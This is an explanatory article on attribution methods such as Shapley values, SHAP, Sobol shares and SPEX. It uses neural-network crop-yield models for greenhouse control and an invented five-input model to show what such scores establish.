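# Explaining which inputs drove a neural network's recommendation: attribution methods and what they establish, with greenhouse control as the example

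## What is being explained when a network recommends greenhouse settings?

Attribution methods give each input of a trained model a score for its part in the model's output. They are mainly used on neural networks, which compute their output from a large set of fitted numbers called weights. Nobody can tell by looking at the weights which inputs mattered for a given result. In horticulture, such networks predict crop yield, and software can use them to choose growing conditions by trying many settings in the network and reporting those with the best predicted result. A grower who is told to run the lamps harder and dose more carbon dioxide (CO2), for example, will want to know which inputs led to that recommendation. This question has three versions that sound much the same. Attribution scores answer one of them, but the other two need other evidence.

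### From sensor records to a recommendation

*Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control* (Liu, Choi and Liu, 2025) describes greenhouse control as a closed loop. Sensors measure the climate and the plants, a controller picks values for the equipment, the equipment changes the climate, and the sensors measure again. A recommendation system with several parts takes the controller's place in this loop.

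A yield model is a function that takes greenhouse settings and conditions and returns a predicted yield. When the model is a neural network, training adjusts its weights until its outputs come close to the recorded yields. Sensors supply much more of the data than harvests do. In the capsicum greenhouse studied in *Explainable Deep Learning for Greenhouse Horticulture* (2026), instruments logged the climate every five minutes but the crop was harvested only twice a week, so the researchers drew straight lines between harvests to get a yield figure for every five-minute step.

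The yield model predicts a yield for whatever settings someone enters. The recommendation comes from a separate search procedure, which tries different settings in the model and picks the combination with the best prediction within the permitted limits.

*iGrow* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2021) describes a complete system for controlling a tomato greenhouse with three neural networks. One predicts the next hour's indoor climate from the outside weather, the control setpoints and the present climate. Another predicts crop growth from the climate, and the third predicts daily yield from the state of the crop. A genetic algorithm (a search that keeps the best candidates of each round and varies them) then looks for the season-long strategy with the highest net profit, and the system sends the resulting setpoints to the greenhouse. As measurements come in, the system retunes the networks and repeats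 the search. *Embedding a Long Short-Term Memory Network in a Constraint Programming Framework* (van Bokkem, van den Hemel and colleagues, 2023) uses a network only to predict the indoor climate. A short formula calculates crop growth from the climate, and a constraint solver searches for the most profitable actions. In both systems the networks make predictions and a search chooses the settings, so it is imprecise to say that the network recommended them.

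Some systems recommend settings without the search. In *Explainable AI for Smart Greenhouse Control*, Bashir, Henna and Furey (2025) sorted 16 greenhouse actuators, including lamps, vents, heating and screens, into six classes of settings and trained a network to predict the class from sensor readings. On test data, its predictions matched the control records of a past growing competition 95% of the time. Attribution scores show which readings push the network towards a class of settings, but not whether those settings raise yield, because the network does not predict yield.

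### Which inputs can the grower change?

A yield model usually takes in more than settings. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) describes the competition that supplied those records, in which five teams controlled their own greenhouse compartments remotely and a group of Dutch growers ran a sixth by hand. The control inputs, which the teams could set, included the lamps, screens, minimum pipe temperatures, vent opening, humidity deficit, CO2 concentration and time between irrigation turns. Sensors also measured the weather (sunlight, wind, and outside temperature and humidity) and the combined effects of the settings and weather, such as the indoor air temperature and the amount, salt content and acidity of the water that drained from the plants' root zone.

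Drainage is an input that can be mistaken for a setting. The compartment with the heaviest irrigation received 832 litres per square metre over the season, and its crop took up 537. The drain reading therefore depends on both how much water the grower supplied and how much the crop took up. Temperature causes a similar confusion because it can enter a model twice, as the setpoint, which is a control input, and as the measured air temperature, which also depends on the sun and the vents.

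The networks in the capsicum study take 20 inputs, eight of them weather variables. The paper counts the other twelve as controlled, although at least three of them record drain water. When the researchers scored the inputs with a variant of SHAP (a widely used family of attribution methods), radiation and drainage were the dominant contributors to predicted yield. Radiation here means sunlight outside the glass, and none of the 20 inputs is lamp light, so the ranking is not evidence for buying lamps, though a grower might read it that way. The ranking may describe the networks fairly without offering any advice on how to run the greenhouse.

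### An invented model

A formula small enough to check by hand makes it easier to see what different explanations claim. The model below is invented, and its coefficients come from no greenhouse and no dataset. It has five control inputs: lamp light L, CO2 dosing C, temperature setpoint T, humidity H and nutrient strength E (the concentration of fertiliser in the irrigation water). Each runs on a coded scale from −1, the lowest permitted value, to 1, the highest. The weather stays fixed. Predicted yield, in arbitrary units, is

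f = 50 + 6L + 4C + 3LC − 5(T − 0.4)² + 0.2H + 0.1E

Light and CO2 each raise f on their own. The term 3LC is an interaction, the part of an effect that appears only when two or more inputs change together. The best temperature is 0.4, and f falls with the square of the distance from it. Humidity and nutrient strength have little effect on f. Unlike a real yield model, this one has a readable formula, so that anyone can compare an explanation of f with f itself.

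The grower's current settings are all 0, which gives f = 50 − 5(0.4)² = 49.2. A search of the permitted range for the highest predicted yield gives L = C = H = E = 1 and T = 0.4, where f = 63.3. The gain in predicted yield to be explained is 14.1.

### Three questions about one recommendation

Suppose the grower now asks why the software recommends the new settings.

The grower may want to know what raised the predicted yield from 49.2 to 63.3. This question is about the function f, and anyone can answer it by running f on different inputs, even if f is a poor model of tomatoes.

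The grower may instead want to know why the software chose this setting over another. The answer depends on the search's objective and limits as well as on f. In the invented example, L stops at 1 only because the permitted range ends there. If lamp light cost the equivalent of more than 9 units of yield per unit of L, and the software maximised yield minus that cost, it would turn the lamps down to −1 without any change in f. Real systems work the same way. The solver of van Bokkem and colleagues weighs a tomato price against gas and electricity prices. On the day they tested, it used the lamps more than an experienced grower had, and chose a plan costing 0.05 euros per square metre instead of 0.01 because predicted revenue rose from 0.30 to 0.45. If electricity had been more expensive, the same network could have led to a different plan. A safety rule can also override the prediction. The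 controller of Fink, Daniels and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based model identification for greenhouse climate control*, works the vents under a hard wind-speed limit. On a gusty day that limit may decide the opening, whatever indoor temperature the network predicts.

The most important commercial question is what would happen to the crop. Van Bokkem and colleagues report 385 grams of growth per square metre over one August day for their system's plan, against 257 for the grower's. Both figures are predictions, because the researchers ran the grower's actions through the same models and did not weigh any tomatoes for the comparison. Cao and colleagues measured actual harvests. In their second pilot, the software ran seven greenhouses and expert growers ran two; yield was about 10% higher under the software and net profit about 93% higher. These results are evidence about the crop, though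 the control group was small. But they reflect the whole strategy, so a grower cannot tell from them whether the light, the CO2, the irrigation or the temperature made the difference. Finding out may also take time since, as Liu and colleagues point out, a heating decision may show its effect on yield only days or months later.

Researchers do not always separate these questions. Liu and colleagues want farm software to present the "logical causality" behind its decisions, so that people can trust the outcomes to be productive and safe. But even a complete and accurate account of how predictions, prices and limits led to a decision would not guarantee a good harvest, because the harvest depends on what happens in the plant.

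### What an attribution claims

Attribution addresses the question about predicted yield. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the standard definition in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. For a function F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a baseline input x′, an attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x), relative to the baseline. They justify the baseline by noting that when people blame something for an outcome, they compare the outcome with what would have happened in its absence.

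For a network that recognises objects in pictures, a black image can represent the absence of input. A greenhouse has no obvious equivalent, since it always has a temperature, even when the lamps are off. The current settings are a sensible baseline for a grower who is thinking of changing them. In the invented example, this baseline leaves 14.1 units to divide among the inputs, if the method's scores add up to the difference between the two predictions. Methods with that property can still divide the total differently, because their formulas treat the interaction between light and CO2 differently.

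The baseline can also be a set of inputs. *An Input-Frugal Deep Learning Framework for Weather-Driven National Crop-Yield Forecasting* (2026), a study of Brazilian soybean, uses all the training instances as the background for its SHAP scores. Each score is local, meaning that it concerns a single prediction. It is positive if the input raised that prediction relative to the baseline and negative if the input lowered it. The study then averages the absolute values of each input's scores to get a global score, which describes a range of inputs. The global score ignores sign, so an input that raises half the predictions and lowers the other half can still rank high.

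An input's local importance can differ greatly from its global importance. In the invented model, moving T from 0 to 0.4 adds only 0.8 to the prediction, so temperature plays a small part in this recommendation. Moving T from −1 to 0.4 would add 9.8, more than the 6 that light adds by itself, so it would be wrong to conclude that temperature matters little in the model as a whole.

Hemming and colleagues found something similar in a simulation built from equations for greenhouse physics and plant growth, with no neural network. They varied each team's lamp light by up to three hours a day, temperature by up to 2 °C, and CO2 setpoint by −100 to +50 parts per million. Net profit responded much more strongly to light than to temperature or CO2. The researchers took the small gains from extra CO2 as a sign that most teams were already close to the best dosing. The ranking therefore applies to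 those strategies and ranges, and could well differ in a greenhouse with badly chosen temperatures.

### "Light and CO2" as a short answer

For the grower in the invented example, a full list of five scores is accurate but takes some reading. It is easier to change some of the settings, leave the rest at 0, and run the model again.

| Settings moved to their recommended values | Predicted yield | Gain over current settings |
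|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 0 |
| Light only | 55.2 | 6.0 |
| CO2 only | 53.2 | 4.0 |
| Light and CO2 | 62.2 | 13.0 |
| Temperature, humidity and nutrient strength | 50.3 | 1.1 |
| All five | 63.3 | 14.1 |

Changing only light and CO2 recovers 13.0 of the 14.1 units, or 92%, so "light and CO2" is a good short answer to the question about predicted yield. It can be short because the other three inputs add little to this gain. That may not hold for a real model with dozens of inputs, so it would need to be tested. A grower who wants to change as few settings as possible can also use the answer to choose which two to change. But it leaves out that the two changes work best together. If a grower raises the light now and waits until next month to change the CO2, the model predicts a gain of only 6.0 units in the meantime, less than half of the full gain.

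An answer of this kind is a heuristic explanation, an approximate account of which inputs mattered that doesn't require working out the network's internal computation. A mechanistic explanation would describe that computation: which parts of the network respond to light, how they combine with the parts that respond to CO2, and how the result reaches the output. Mechanistic interpretability research attempts this, much as an engineer might reconstruct a program from its compiled code.

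Attribution does not describe a network's internal computation, and by one influential standard it should not. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that two networks with equal outputs for every input must receive identical attributions, even if they are built differently. They call this implementation invariance and criticise several earlier methods for violating it. In the invented model, one network might compute the interaction by multiplying L and C directly. Another might get the same result by squaring their sum, subtracting the square of their difference, and dividing by 4. An invariant method scores the two networks alike, so nobody can tell from the scores which computation took place. Nor could they tell from the formula for f, even though it fully describes how the output depends on the inputs. This doesn't matter for a decision about lamps and CO2, because both networks would lead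 the search to the same settings. But someone who wants to know whether a network has learned anything resembling photosynthesis, or has only fitted a curve to past seasons, would have to examine its internal computation.

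## Do a few inputs carry most of the model's output, and how can that be checked?

A short answer such as "light and CO2" works only if the inputs it leaves out have little effect. A model has sparse dependence when a few of its many inputs account for nearly all the variation in its output. Anyone who can run a yield model can test for this, and most of the tools for doing so are older than today's neural networks.

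### Sparsity in factory experiments

The idea comes from industrial statistics, where trials are expensive and many factors might matter. *Some New Ideas in the Analysis of Screening Designs* (Box and Meyer, 1985) discusses a welding experiment by Japan's national railway with nine factors, each at two levels. Testing every combination would have taken 512 trials. The engineers ran 16, and only the drying period and the welded material seemed to change the average strength by more than noise could readily explain.

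Experiments this small rely on what Box and Meyer call effect sparsity, the assumption that only a small proportion of the possible effects are active and the rest are inert. They had already used the term in their 1984 report *Analyzing Two-Level Fractional Factorial Experiments for Possible Dispersion Effects*. Factor sparsity is the related assumption that only a few factors matter and that every effect, including every interaction, comes from those few. If this is true of the welds, the 16 trials amount to four repeats of each combination of drying period and material, because the other seven factors make no difference.

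From published experiments, Box and Meyer estimated that the chance of an effect being active is between 0.15 and 0.45. About two to seven of 15 effects would then be active, so the degree of sparsity varied even in the field that named it. The purpose of screening, according to *Finding The Active Factors in Fractionated Screening Experiments*, is to identify the active factors so that more extensive experiments can then concentrate on them.

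### A function of many inputs that depends on few

Under the stricter mathematical definition, a function f of n inputs has sparse dependence if it equals a function g of only k of them, with k much smaller than n. For k = 2, f(x₁, …, xₙ) = g(xᵢ, xⱼ) for some pair of inputs i and j. In *Approximation of Functions of Few Variables in High Dimensions*, DeVore, Petrova and Wojtaszczyk (2009) asked how many runs it takes to recover such a function when the relevant inputs are unknown.

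The method is easiest to follow when only one input matters. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, numbered from 0 to 999 in ten-digit binary, and that running the function with every input low gives a different result from running it with every input high. Ten more runs are enough to find the relevant input. The first of these sets every input whose number has 1 as its first digit to high and the others to low. The output matches the all-high result if the relevant input's first digit is 1, and the all-low result if it is 0. The other nine runs find the remaining digits in the same way.

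When k of the n inputs matter, the number of runs grows in proportion to Lᵏ × log₂ n, where a larger L means a finer and more accurate reconstruction. Adding irrelevant inputs therefore increases the number of runs only slightly, while each additional relevant input multiplies it by L. With L = 10, going from two relevant inputs to six raises Lᵏ from 100 to a million. DeVore and colleagues also treat functions that a function of k inputs can approximate to within some tolerance ε, which is the realistic case for a neural network.

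When a model's output depends mostly on a few inputs, a short explanation can be accurate because the omitted inputs can't change the output much. If the model f equals g(xᵢ, xⱼ), someone who knows g and those two inputs can predict every output, whatever the values of the other inputs. If f stays within ε of g, the prediction is off by at most ε.

In a dense model, where many inputs have some effect, a short list of the largest contributions can be correct and still mislead. Suppose three of 20 inputs each raise a prediction by 2 units and the other 17 each lower it by 0.5. The prediction falls by 2.5 units, yet a list of the three largest contributions contains only inputs that raised it. A short list should therefore come with the share of the output it accounts for.

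### Measuring importance over a whole range

Morris screening, which the statistician Max Morris proposed in 1991, is a useful first check because it takes few model runs. The analyst picks a random combination of inputs, changes one of them by a fixed step, and divides the change in output by the size of the step to get a slope. The analyst then changes each of the other inputs in turn, one step each. With five inputs, doing this from 20 starting points takes 120 runs and gives 20 slopes for each input. An input with steep slopes is important. If an input's slopes vary widely, its effect depends on its own starting value or on the other inputs.

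With very small steps, the slope for light in the invented model is 6 + 3C, which averages 6 and ranges from 3 to 9. The slope for CO2 is 4 + 3L, which averages 4. The slope for temperature is 4 − 10T, which falls from 14 at the coldest permitted setpoint to −6 at the warmest. It also averages 4, but only because positive and negative slopes partly cancel, so analysts usually average the absolute values, which gives 5.8. Humidity and nutrient strength have constant slopes of 0.2 and 0.1, so the analyst can safely drop them. The slope for light varies because of an interaction and the slope for temperature varies because of a curve, but the amount of variation alone isn't enough to tell these two causes apart.

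If the inputs vary independently, the variance of the model's output splits exactly into a part for each input alone, a part for each pair, and so on for larger groups. A Sobol share, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is one of these parts divided by the total variance.

The shares for the invented model follow from the variance of each term. If each input varies uniformly between −1 and 1, its mean is 0 and its variance is 1/3. The term 6L then has a variance of 36/3 = 12, and 4C has a variance of 16/3 = 5.33. The product LC has a variance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so 3LC has a variance of 9 × 1/9 = 1. The temperature term expands to −5T² + 4T − 0.8. T² has a variance of 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45 and is uncorrelated with T, so the whole term has a variance of 25 × 4/45 + 16/3 = 7.56.

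| Part of the model | Variance | Sobol share |
|---|---|---|
| Light alone | 12.00 | 46.3% |
| Temperature alone | 7.56 | 29.2% |
| CO2 alone | 5.33 | 20.6% |
| Interaction of light and CO2 | 1.00 | 3.9% |
| Humidity and nutrient strength | 0.02 | under 0.1% |
| Total | 25.91 | 100% |

Three of the five inputs account for more than 99.9% of the variance in the output, so the invented model has sparse dependence over its permitted range. A neural network has no short formula to expand, so software has to estimate the shares from many runs of the network.

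Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on an input. The analyst shuffles that input's values among the records and measures how much the prediction error grows. Unlike the other two measures, this one needs recorded yields. It can give a low score to an input whose information another input duplicates. Suppose the invented model fitted its records perfectly and the recorded inputs varied independently over the full range. Shuffling light would raise the mean squared error from 0 to 26, shuffling temperature to 15.1, and shuffling CO2 to 12.7. Each figure is twice the variance of all the terms that contain the input, so the interaction between light and CO2 counts towards both.

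### Why temperature can rank second and still hardly matter

Temperature has the second-largest Sobol share, but it accounts for only 0.8 of the 14.1 units the grower would gain. Both results are right, because the Sobol share is calculated over the whole permitted range and this grower's temperature setpoint is already close to the best one.

The share also depends on the range the analyst chooses. If temperature varied only between 0 and 0.8 while the other inputs kept their full range, its share would fall from 29.2% to 0.3% with no change to the model. A published ranking is therefore hard to use without the ranges used to compute it.

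In real yield models too, the most important input depends on whether someone asks why yields have changed over 20 years or why last season was poor. *An Input-Frugal Deep Learning Framework for Weather-Driven National Crop-Yield Forecasting*, the study of Brazilian soybean, includes the crop year as an input to stand in for gradual improvements in technology and management. SHAP scores suggest that the crop year explains most of the long-run trend in predicted yield, while weather and regional conditions explain most of the year-to-year deviations.

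### Keeping the top inputs and resetting the rest

To test whether a few inputs account for most of the gain, the analyst ranks the inputs, leaves the top k at their recommended values, resets the others to the baseline and runs the model. The analyst repeats this for different values of k and plots the share of the gain that remains against k. If the curve rises steeply and then levels off, a short list of inputs is enough.

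The table gives two such curves for the invented recommendation. One ranks the inputs by how much each raises the prediction when changed alone, and the other ranks them by Sobol share.

| Inputs kept | Gain kept, ranked by individual gain | Gain kept, ranked by Sobol share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% (light) | 43% (light) |
| 2 | 92% (adds CO2) | 48% (adds temperature) |
| 3 | 98% (adds temperature) | 98% (adds CO2) |
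| 4 | 99% (adds humidity) | 99% (adds humidity) |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

With the Sobol ranking, the top two inputs keep less than half the gain, although a different pair would keep 92%. A slowly rising curve can therefore mean that the model relies on many inputs, or only that the ranking measures something other than the gain kept. A steep curve for one recommendation is evidence only about that recommendation, so a claim about the model in general would require repeating the test on many recommendations.

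Some researchers run the test in reverse, resetting the top inputs and measuring how much of the output disappears, which can give a different answer. Keeping only light preserves 6 units of the gain, but resetting only light removes 9, because the 3-unit interaction disappears too.

### Where the test fails

When inputs interact strongly, ranking them by their individual gains can put the most important ones last. Take another invented model with 20 inputs, in which predicted yield is 50 + 8LC plus 0.1 times each of the other 18 inputs, where L is light and C is CO2. Every input has a baseline of 0 and a recommended value of 1, so the total gain is 9.8. Light and CO2 together add 8 units, or 82% of the gain, but either one adds nothing when it changes alone, so both rank last. The curve rises to 18% over the first 18 inputs, stays there for the 19th, and jumps to 100% with the last. It resembles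 the curve of a dense model, even though two inputs produce most of the gain.

Ranking inputs by their average effect solves the problem in this example. Light adds 8 units when CO2 is at its recommended value and none when CO2 is at the baseline, so its average effect is 4. Shapley values use averages of this kind. Testing every pair would also work, since 20 inputs form only 190 pairs, but they form 1,140 groups of three, and the number keeps rising up to groups of ten.

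Screening methods often use assumptions to limit the search. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) still relies on factor sparsity and adds a rule called strong heredity, which allows an interaction between two factors only if each also has an effect of its own. This rules out most combinations. It would also exclude the term 8LC in an experiment that tested light and CO2 at −1 and 1, because raising the light helps at high CO2 and does equal harm at low CO2, so its average effect is zero. Methods that search for the relevant inputs directly, like that of DeVore and colleagues, don't need the rule. But as *Learning Sparse Additive Models with Interactions in High Dimensions* (2016) points out, their design doesn't extend to identifying which of those inputs interact.

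Impossible combinations of inputs are a more serious problem in a greenhouse. Drainage, for instance, rises and falls with irrigation. If a yield model had both as inputs, an analyst might keep irrigation high and reset drainage to zero. No training record combines heavy watering with no drainage, so the model's output is an extrapolation, and a large change in it may have little to do with the importance of drainage. Shuffling one input at a time and sampling the inputs independently to estimate Sobol shares both create the same kind of mismatch.

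A simple remedy is to change physically linked inputs together and score them as a group. Another is to change only the control inputs and use a climate model, such as the one in Cao and colleagues' tomato system, to recalculate the resulting indoor conditions. Either is better than resetting sensor readings one by one, though the second adds the climate model's own errors.

### Searching for sparse interactions

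The interaction problem is much larger for large language models, because every word they receive can count as an input. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" a positive score each, although the two words make the sentence positive only in combination. Earlier methods for scoring interactions worked through all combinations up to a certain size, which limited them to about 20 inputs. SPEX can handle about 1,000 because it assumes that only a few interactions matter.

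SPEX hides different sets of words behind a neutral marker and records the model's output each time. It chooses the sets using an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering a message from a noisy transmission. This lets SPEX identify the important combinations from the outputs without trying every combination. It then builds a formula with one term for each important input or combination.

Kang and colleagues judge the formula by its faithfulness, the share of the variation in the model's output that it reproduces when they hide words at random. For example, the invented greenhouse model has 32 combinations if each of its five settings is at either its baseline or its recommended value, and a formula with only light, CO2 and their interaction reproduces 99.2% of the variation across them. On long texts, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that score each word separately. Hiding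 the inputs that SPEX ranked highest also changed the output more than hiding those the other methods ranked highest. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, SPEX's top three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer.

The method needs about 20,000 model runs for a text with 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number about tenfold without losing faithfulness. They had noticed that when a large combination of inputs matters, the smaller combinations within it usually matter too. In two tasks, dropping one input from an important interaction left a combination that was also important over 80% of the time. So they fitted decision trees, which pick up this structure easily, to the model's outputs and extracted the interactions from the trees.

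About 200 terms were enough to keep the formula faithful. That is a tiny fraction of the possible combinations but still too many for a short answer to a grower, and both papers acknowledge that people find interactions hard to interpret. SPEX also assumes that the important interactions are sparse, and can fail if they are not. The tree-based method relies on the smaller effects that usually accompany interactions, and does worse without them.

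Neither paper tests a crop model. For a small yield network with 20 inputs, neither method may be necessary, because there are only about a million ways to keep some inputs and reset the rest, and a computer could run them all. If the explanation should also cover timing, twenty readings every five minutes come to 5,760 inputs a day, well beyond what Kang and colleagues tried. Hourly averages would reduce this to 480, within the range they tested.

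### Should a transparent model replace the network?

If only a few inputs matter, a grower might ask why anyone needs an opaque network at all. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models people can understand directly, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. Hisatsune and Kamei (2026) take a similar position on greenhouse crops in *Analysis and Visualization of Growth Factors in Agricultural Data Using Explainable AI*, arguing that explaining one opaque model with another method merely stacks one black box on another.

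Researchers trained a network on data from a strawberry greenhouse, where three devices each measured eight variables: CO2, sunlight, soil temperature, soil water, electrical conductivity, humidity, air temperature and air pressure. They trained it to reproduce a farmer's daily grade for quality, which fell from five to two during the study. Training penalised the total size of the network's weights, which pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. It also penalised strong activity in the network's 200 internal units. The researchers then counted the links from each input whose weights were still above a threshold. They classed inputs with 30 or more such links as having a significant effect and those with fewer than 10 as having none.

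Air pressure was significant on all three devices, soil water was significant on two, and CO2 stood out on one. Hisatsune and Kamei say that little is known about how pressure could affect quality and that their observations can't settle the matter. They also warn against treating the results as definitive agricultural conclusions.

Their caution is justified. Each training period had only 24 daily grades, while the links among the 200 internal units alone had 40,000 weights before the penalties removed any. The researchers wanted to identify factors, not to forecast, and they report no test on days left out of training. Link counts are weak evidence of importance, because an input may have many links whose effects cancel, or a few that change the output a lot. Setting air pressure to its average and rerunning the network would better indicate how much it matters. This network therefore needs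 the same checks as any other, even though it was trained to be sparse.

A transparent model in Rudin's sense is one that a person can read, such as a formula with a few curves and interactions. For the first invented model, a formula in light, CO2 and temperature would lose less than 0.1% of the variance, so there would be no good reason to prefer a network. Real crops may be harder to describe with such a formula. In the soybean study, every neural network predicted yield better than ridge regression, a linear method with one readable weight per input. This is only limited evidence that transparency can reduce accuracy, because a slightly richer transparent model could represent curves and interactions that ridge regression can't.

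Even when a few inputs explain each recommendation, a model with only a few inputs may not be enough, because the inputs that matter can change. Lamp light might account for most of the predicted gain in January and vent opening for most of it in July. Every explanation would be short, but a model with only two or three inputs would fail for part of the year. The texts in the SPEX experiments are an extreme case, since the few words that matter change with every text.

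The sensible way to test Rudin's objection is to fit a small transparent model to the inputs that pass the keep-top-k test, then compare its predictions with the network's on harvests not used to train either model. If the two are about equally accurate, the grower should use the small model, because its formula shows exactly how each input affects the prediction. A greenhouse that harvests twice a week produces only about 100 harvest records a year, which may be too few to reveal a modest difference in accuracy. In that case the small model is still the better choice, unless the network has been more accurate over several seasons.

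## How do attribution methods divide one prediction among its inputs?

Keeping some inputs and resetting the rest shows how much of a gain a group of inputs accounts for, but a grower may also want a score for each input. In the invented five-input model, three inputs are easy to score because their effects don't depend on the other settings. Moving temperature to its recommended value adds 0.8 units to the predicted yield, moving humidity adds 0.2, and moving nutrient strength adds 0.1. Light and CO2 account for the other 13 units of the predicted gain, 3 of which come from their interaction. Attribution methods differ mostly in how they assign such shared amounts.

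### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method starts from the current settings, changes one input to its recommended value, records the change in predicted yield, and resets the input before trying the next. Light scores 6 and CO2 scores 4, and the five scores add up to only 11.1 because none includes the interaction. An analyst can also start from the recommended settings and undo one change at a time. Light then scores 9 and CO2 scores 7, and the total is 17.1 because both scores include the full interaction.

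Both sets of scores have practical uses. The model predicts a gain of 6 from brighter lamps if nothing else changes, and a loss of 9 if the lamps fail after the grower has made all the changes. But neither set divides the 14.1 among the inputs.

Changing the inputs one after another, without changing any of them back, produces scores with the right total, but the scores depend on the order. Light scores 6 and CO2 scores 7 if light is changed first, while light scores 9 and CO2 scores 4 if CO2 is changed first.

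Engineers have the same problem when they tune the settings of a learning algorithm and want to know which changes improved on the defaults. Earlier studies switched the settings from default to tuned one after another. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) instead evaluates every mixture of default and tuned settings and uses Shapley values, which don't depend on any single order, to divide the improvement among the settings. The grower's current settings correspond to the defaults, and the recommendation corresponds to the tuned version.

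| Method | Light | CO2 | Temperature | Humidity | Nutrients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time from the current settings | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
| One reversal at a time from the recommendation | 9.0 | 7.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 17.1 |
| In sequence, light before CO2 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 14.1 |
| In sequence, CO2 before light | 9.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 14.1 |
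| Shapley value | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 14.1 |

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised his rule in the early 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the inputs and the winnings are the gain in predicted yield. An input's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the inputs can change. Five inputs have 120 possible orders. Light adds 6 in the half where it changes before CO2 and 9 in the half where it changes after, so its average is 7.5. CO2 adds 4 when it changes before light and 7 when it changes after, so its average is 5.5.

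The same value can be written without orders. Let v(S) be the predicted yield when the inputs in a subset S have their recommended values and the others have their baseline values. With n inputs in total, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With five inputs, it is 1/5 when S is empty or contains all four other inputs, 1/20 when S has one or three members, and 1/30 when it has two. There are more subsets of the middle sizes, so each size carries the same total weight. In other words, light counts equally often as the first input to change, the second, and so on up to the fifth.

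Shapley started from conditions that a fair division should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) lists four conditions. The scores must add up to the whole gain (efficiency). Two inputs that always add the same amount as each other must get equal scores (symmetry). An input that never changes the output must get zero (the dummy condition). The scores for the sum of two models must equal the sum of their separate scores (linearity).

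*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, derives the same rule from different conditions. The most useful is consistency, which requires that an input's score not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before in every situation.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) summarises the proof of uniqueness, which also shows how interactions are divided. Any gain splits into pieces, each appearing only once every input in a particular set has changed. Linearity lets the analyst score each piece separately. The dummy condition restricts a piece to the inputs that produce it, and symmetry and efficiency require those inputs to share it equally. In the invented model, the pieces are 6 for light, 4 for CO2, 3 for the two together, and the three small ones, so light receives 6 plus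 half of 3, or 7.5.

The equal split therefore follows from the conditions rather than from any fact about tomatoes. Dividing the interaction in proportion to what each input adds alone would give light 7.8 and CO2 5.2. That rule violates linearity, a condition that makes calculation easier but has no obvious importance to a grower. All these scores also depend on the baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for flexible models such as neural networks, scores that add up correctly can be no better than guessing for predicting how the output responds to a change in an input.

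### Estimating Shapley values from a sample

Five inputs have 32 subsets, so the exact calculation takes 32 model runs. Twenty inputs have 1,048,576 subsets, and each further input doubles the number. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs. If the baseline is a set of 100 past records instead of one input, each subset takes 100 runs, and the total for 20 inputs rises to about 105 million.

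Permutation sampling avoids this by drawing some of the orders at random. The analyst changes the inputs one at a time in each sampled order, records how much each change adds, and averages each input's results across the orders. Each order of 20 inputs takes 21 runs of the model. The estimates are right on average, and their typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. In the invented model, light scores 6 or 9 with equal probability, so its score from one order has a standard deviation of 1.5. The typical error is 0.15 with 100 orders, and halving it takes 400.

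Running each order both forwards and backwards makes the method much more efficient. Light then comes before CO2 in one direction and after it in the other, and the average is exactly 7.5. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that one order and its reverse are enough to give exact Shapley values whenever the model has no interactions among three or more inputs. With 20 inputs, that takes 40 different runs instead of a million.

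A real network may well have interactions among three or more inputs. Suppose three inputs add 3 units to the prediction only when all of them have changed. In any order, the last input to change receives all 3 units. Reversing the order gives all 3 to the input that originally changed first. Averaging the two orders gives these two inputs 1.5 each and the middle one 0, but the correct scores are 1 each, so the analyst needs several pairs of orders. How much this matters depends on the model. In their tests on learning algorithms, Wever and colleagues found these larger interactions but could explain most of the improvements with the smaller ones.

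KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the same values by regression. The analyst draws random subsets of inputs, sets those inputs to their recommended values and the rest to baseline, and runs the model. The next step is to fit a formula that has one coefficient for each input and predicts the output by adding up the coefficients of the inputs that have changed. The fit must be exact when no inputs have changed and when all of them have. For the subsets in between, the squared errors have the weight

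(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where s is the number of inputs that have changed and C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With 20 inputs, a subset containing a single input has about 49,000 times the weight of one containing ten, although there are far more subsets of ten.

Suppose the only inputs are light and CO2. The model's prediction rises by 6 with light alone, 4 with CO2 alone and 13 with both. The two coefficients must add up to 13, which is 3 more than 6 + 4. Splitting the extra 3 equally minimizes the sum of the squared errors, which gives 7.5 for light and 5.5 for CO2. Lundberg and Lee prove that the weights produce Shapley values for any number of inputs if the regression uses every subset.

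Using a sample of subsets gives an estimate, and Mayer and Wüthrich prove that its error also falls with the square root of the sample size. They derive a formula for the error and tested it on a model with four inputs, repeating the estimate 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes. The formula was accurate even at the smallest size, 256 subsets. An analyst can therefore report a margin of error with each score, which is useful when two inputs have similar scores and their ranking might be due to chance.

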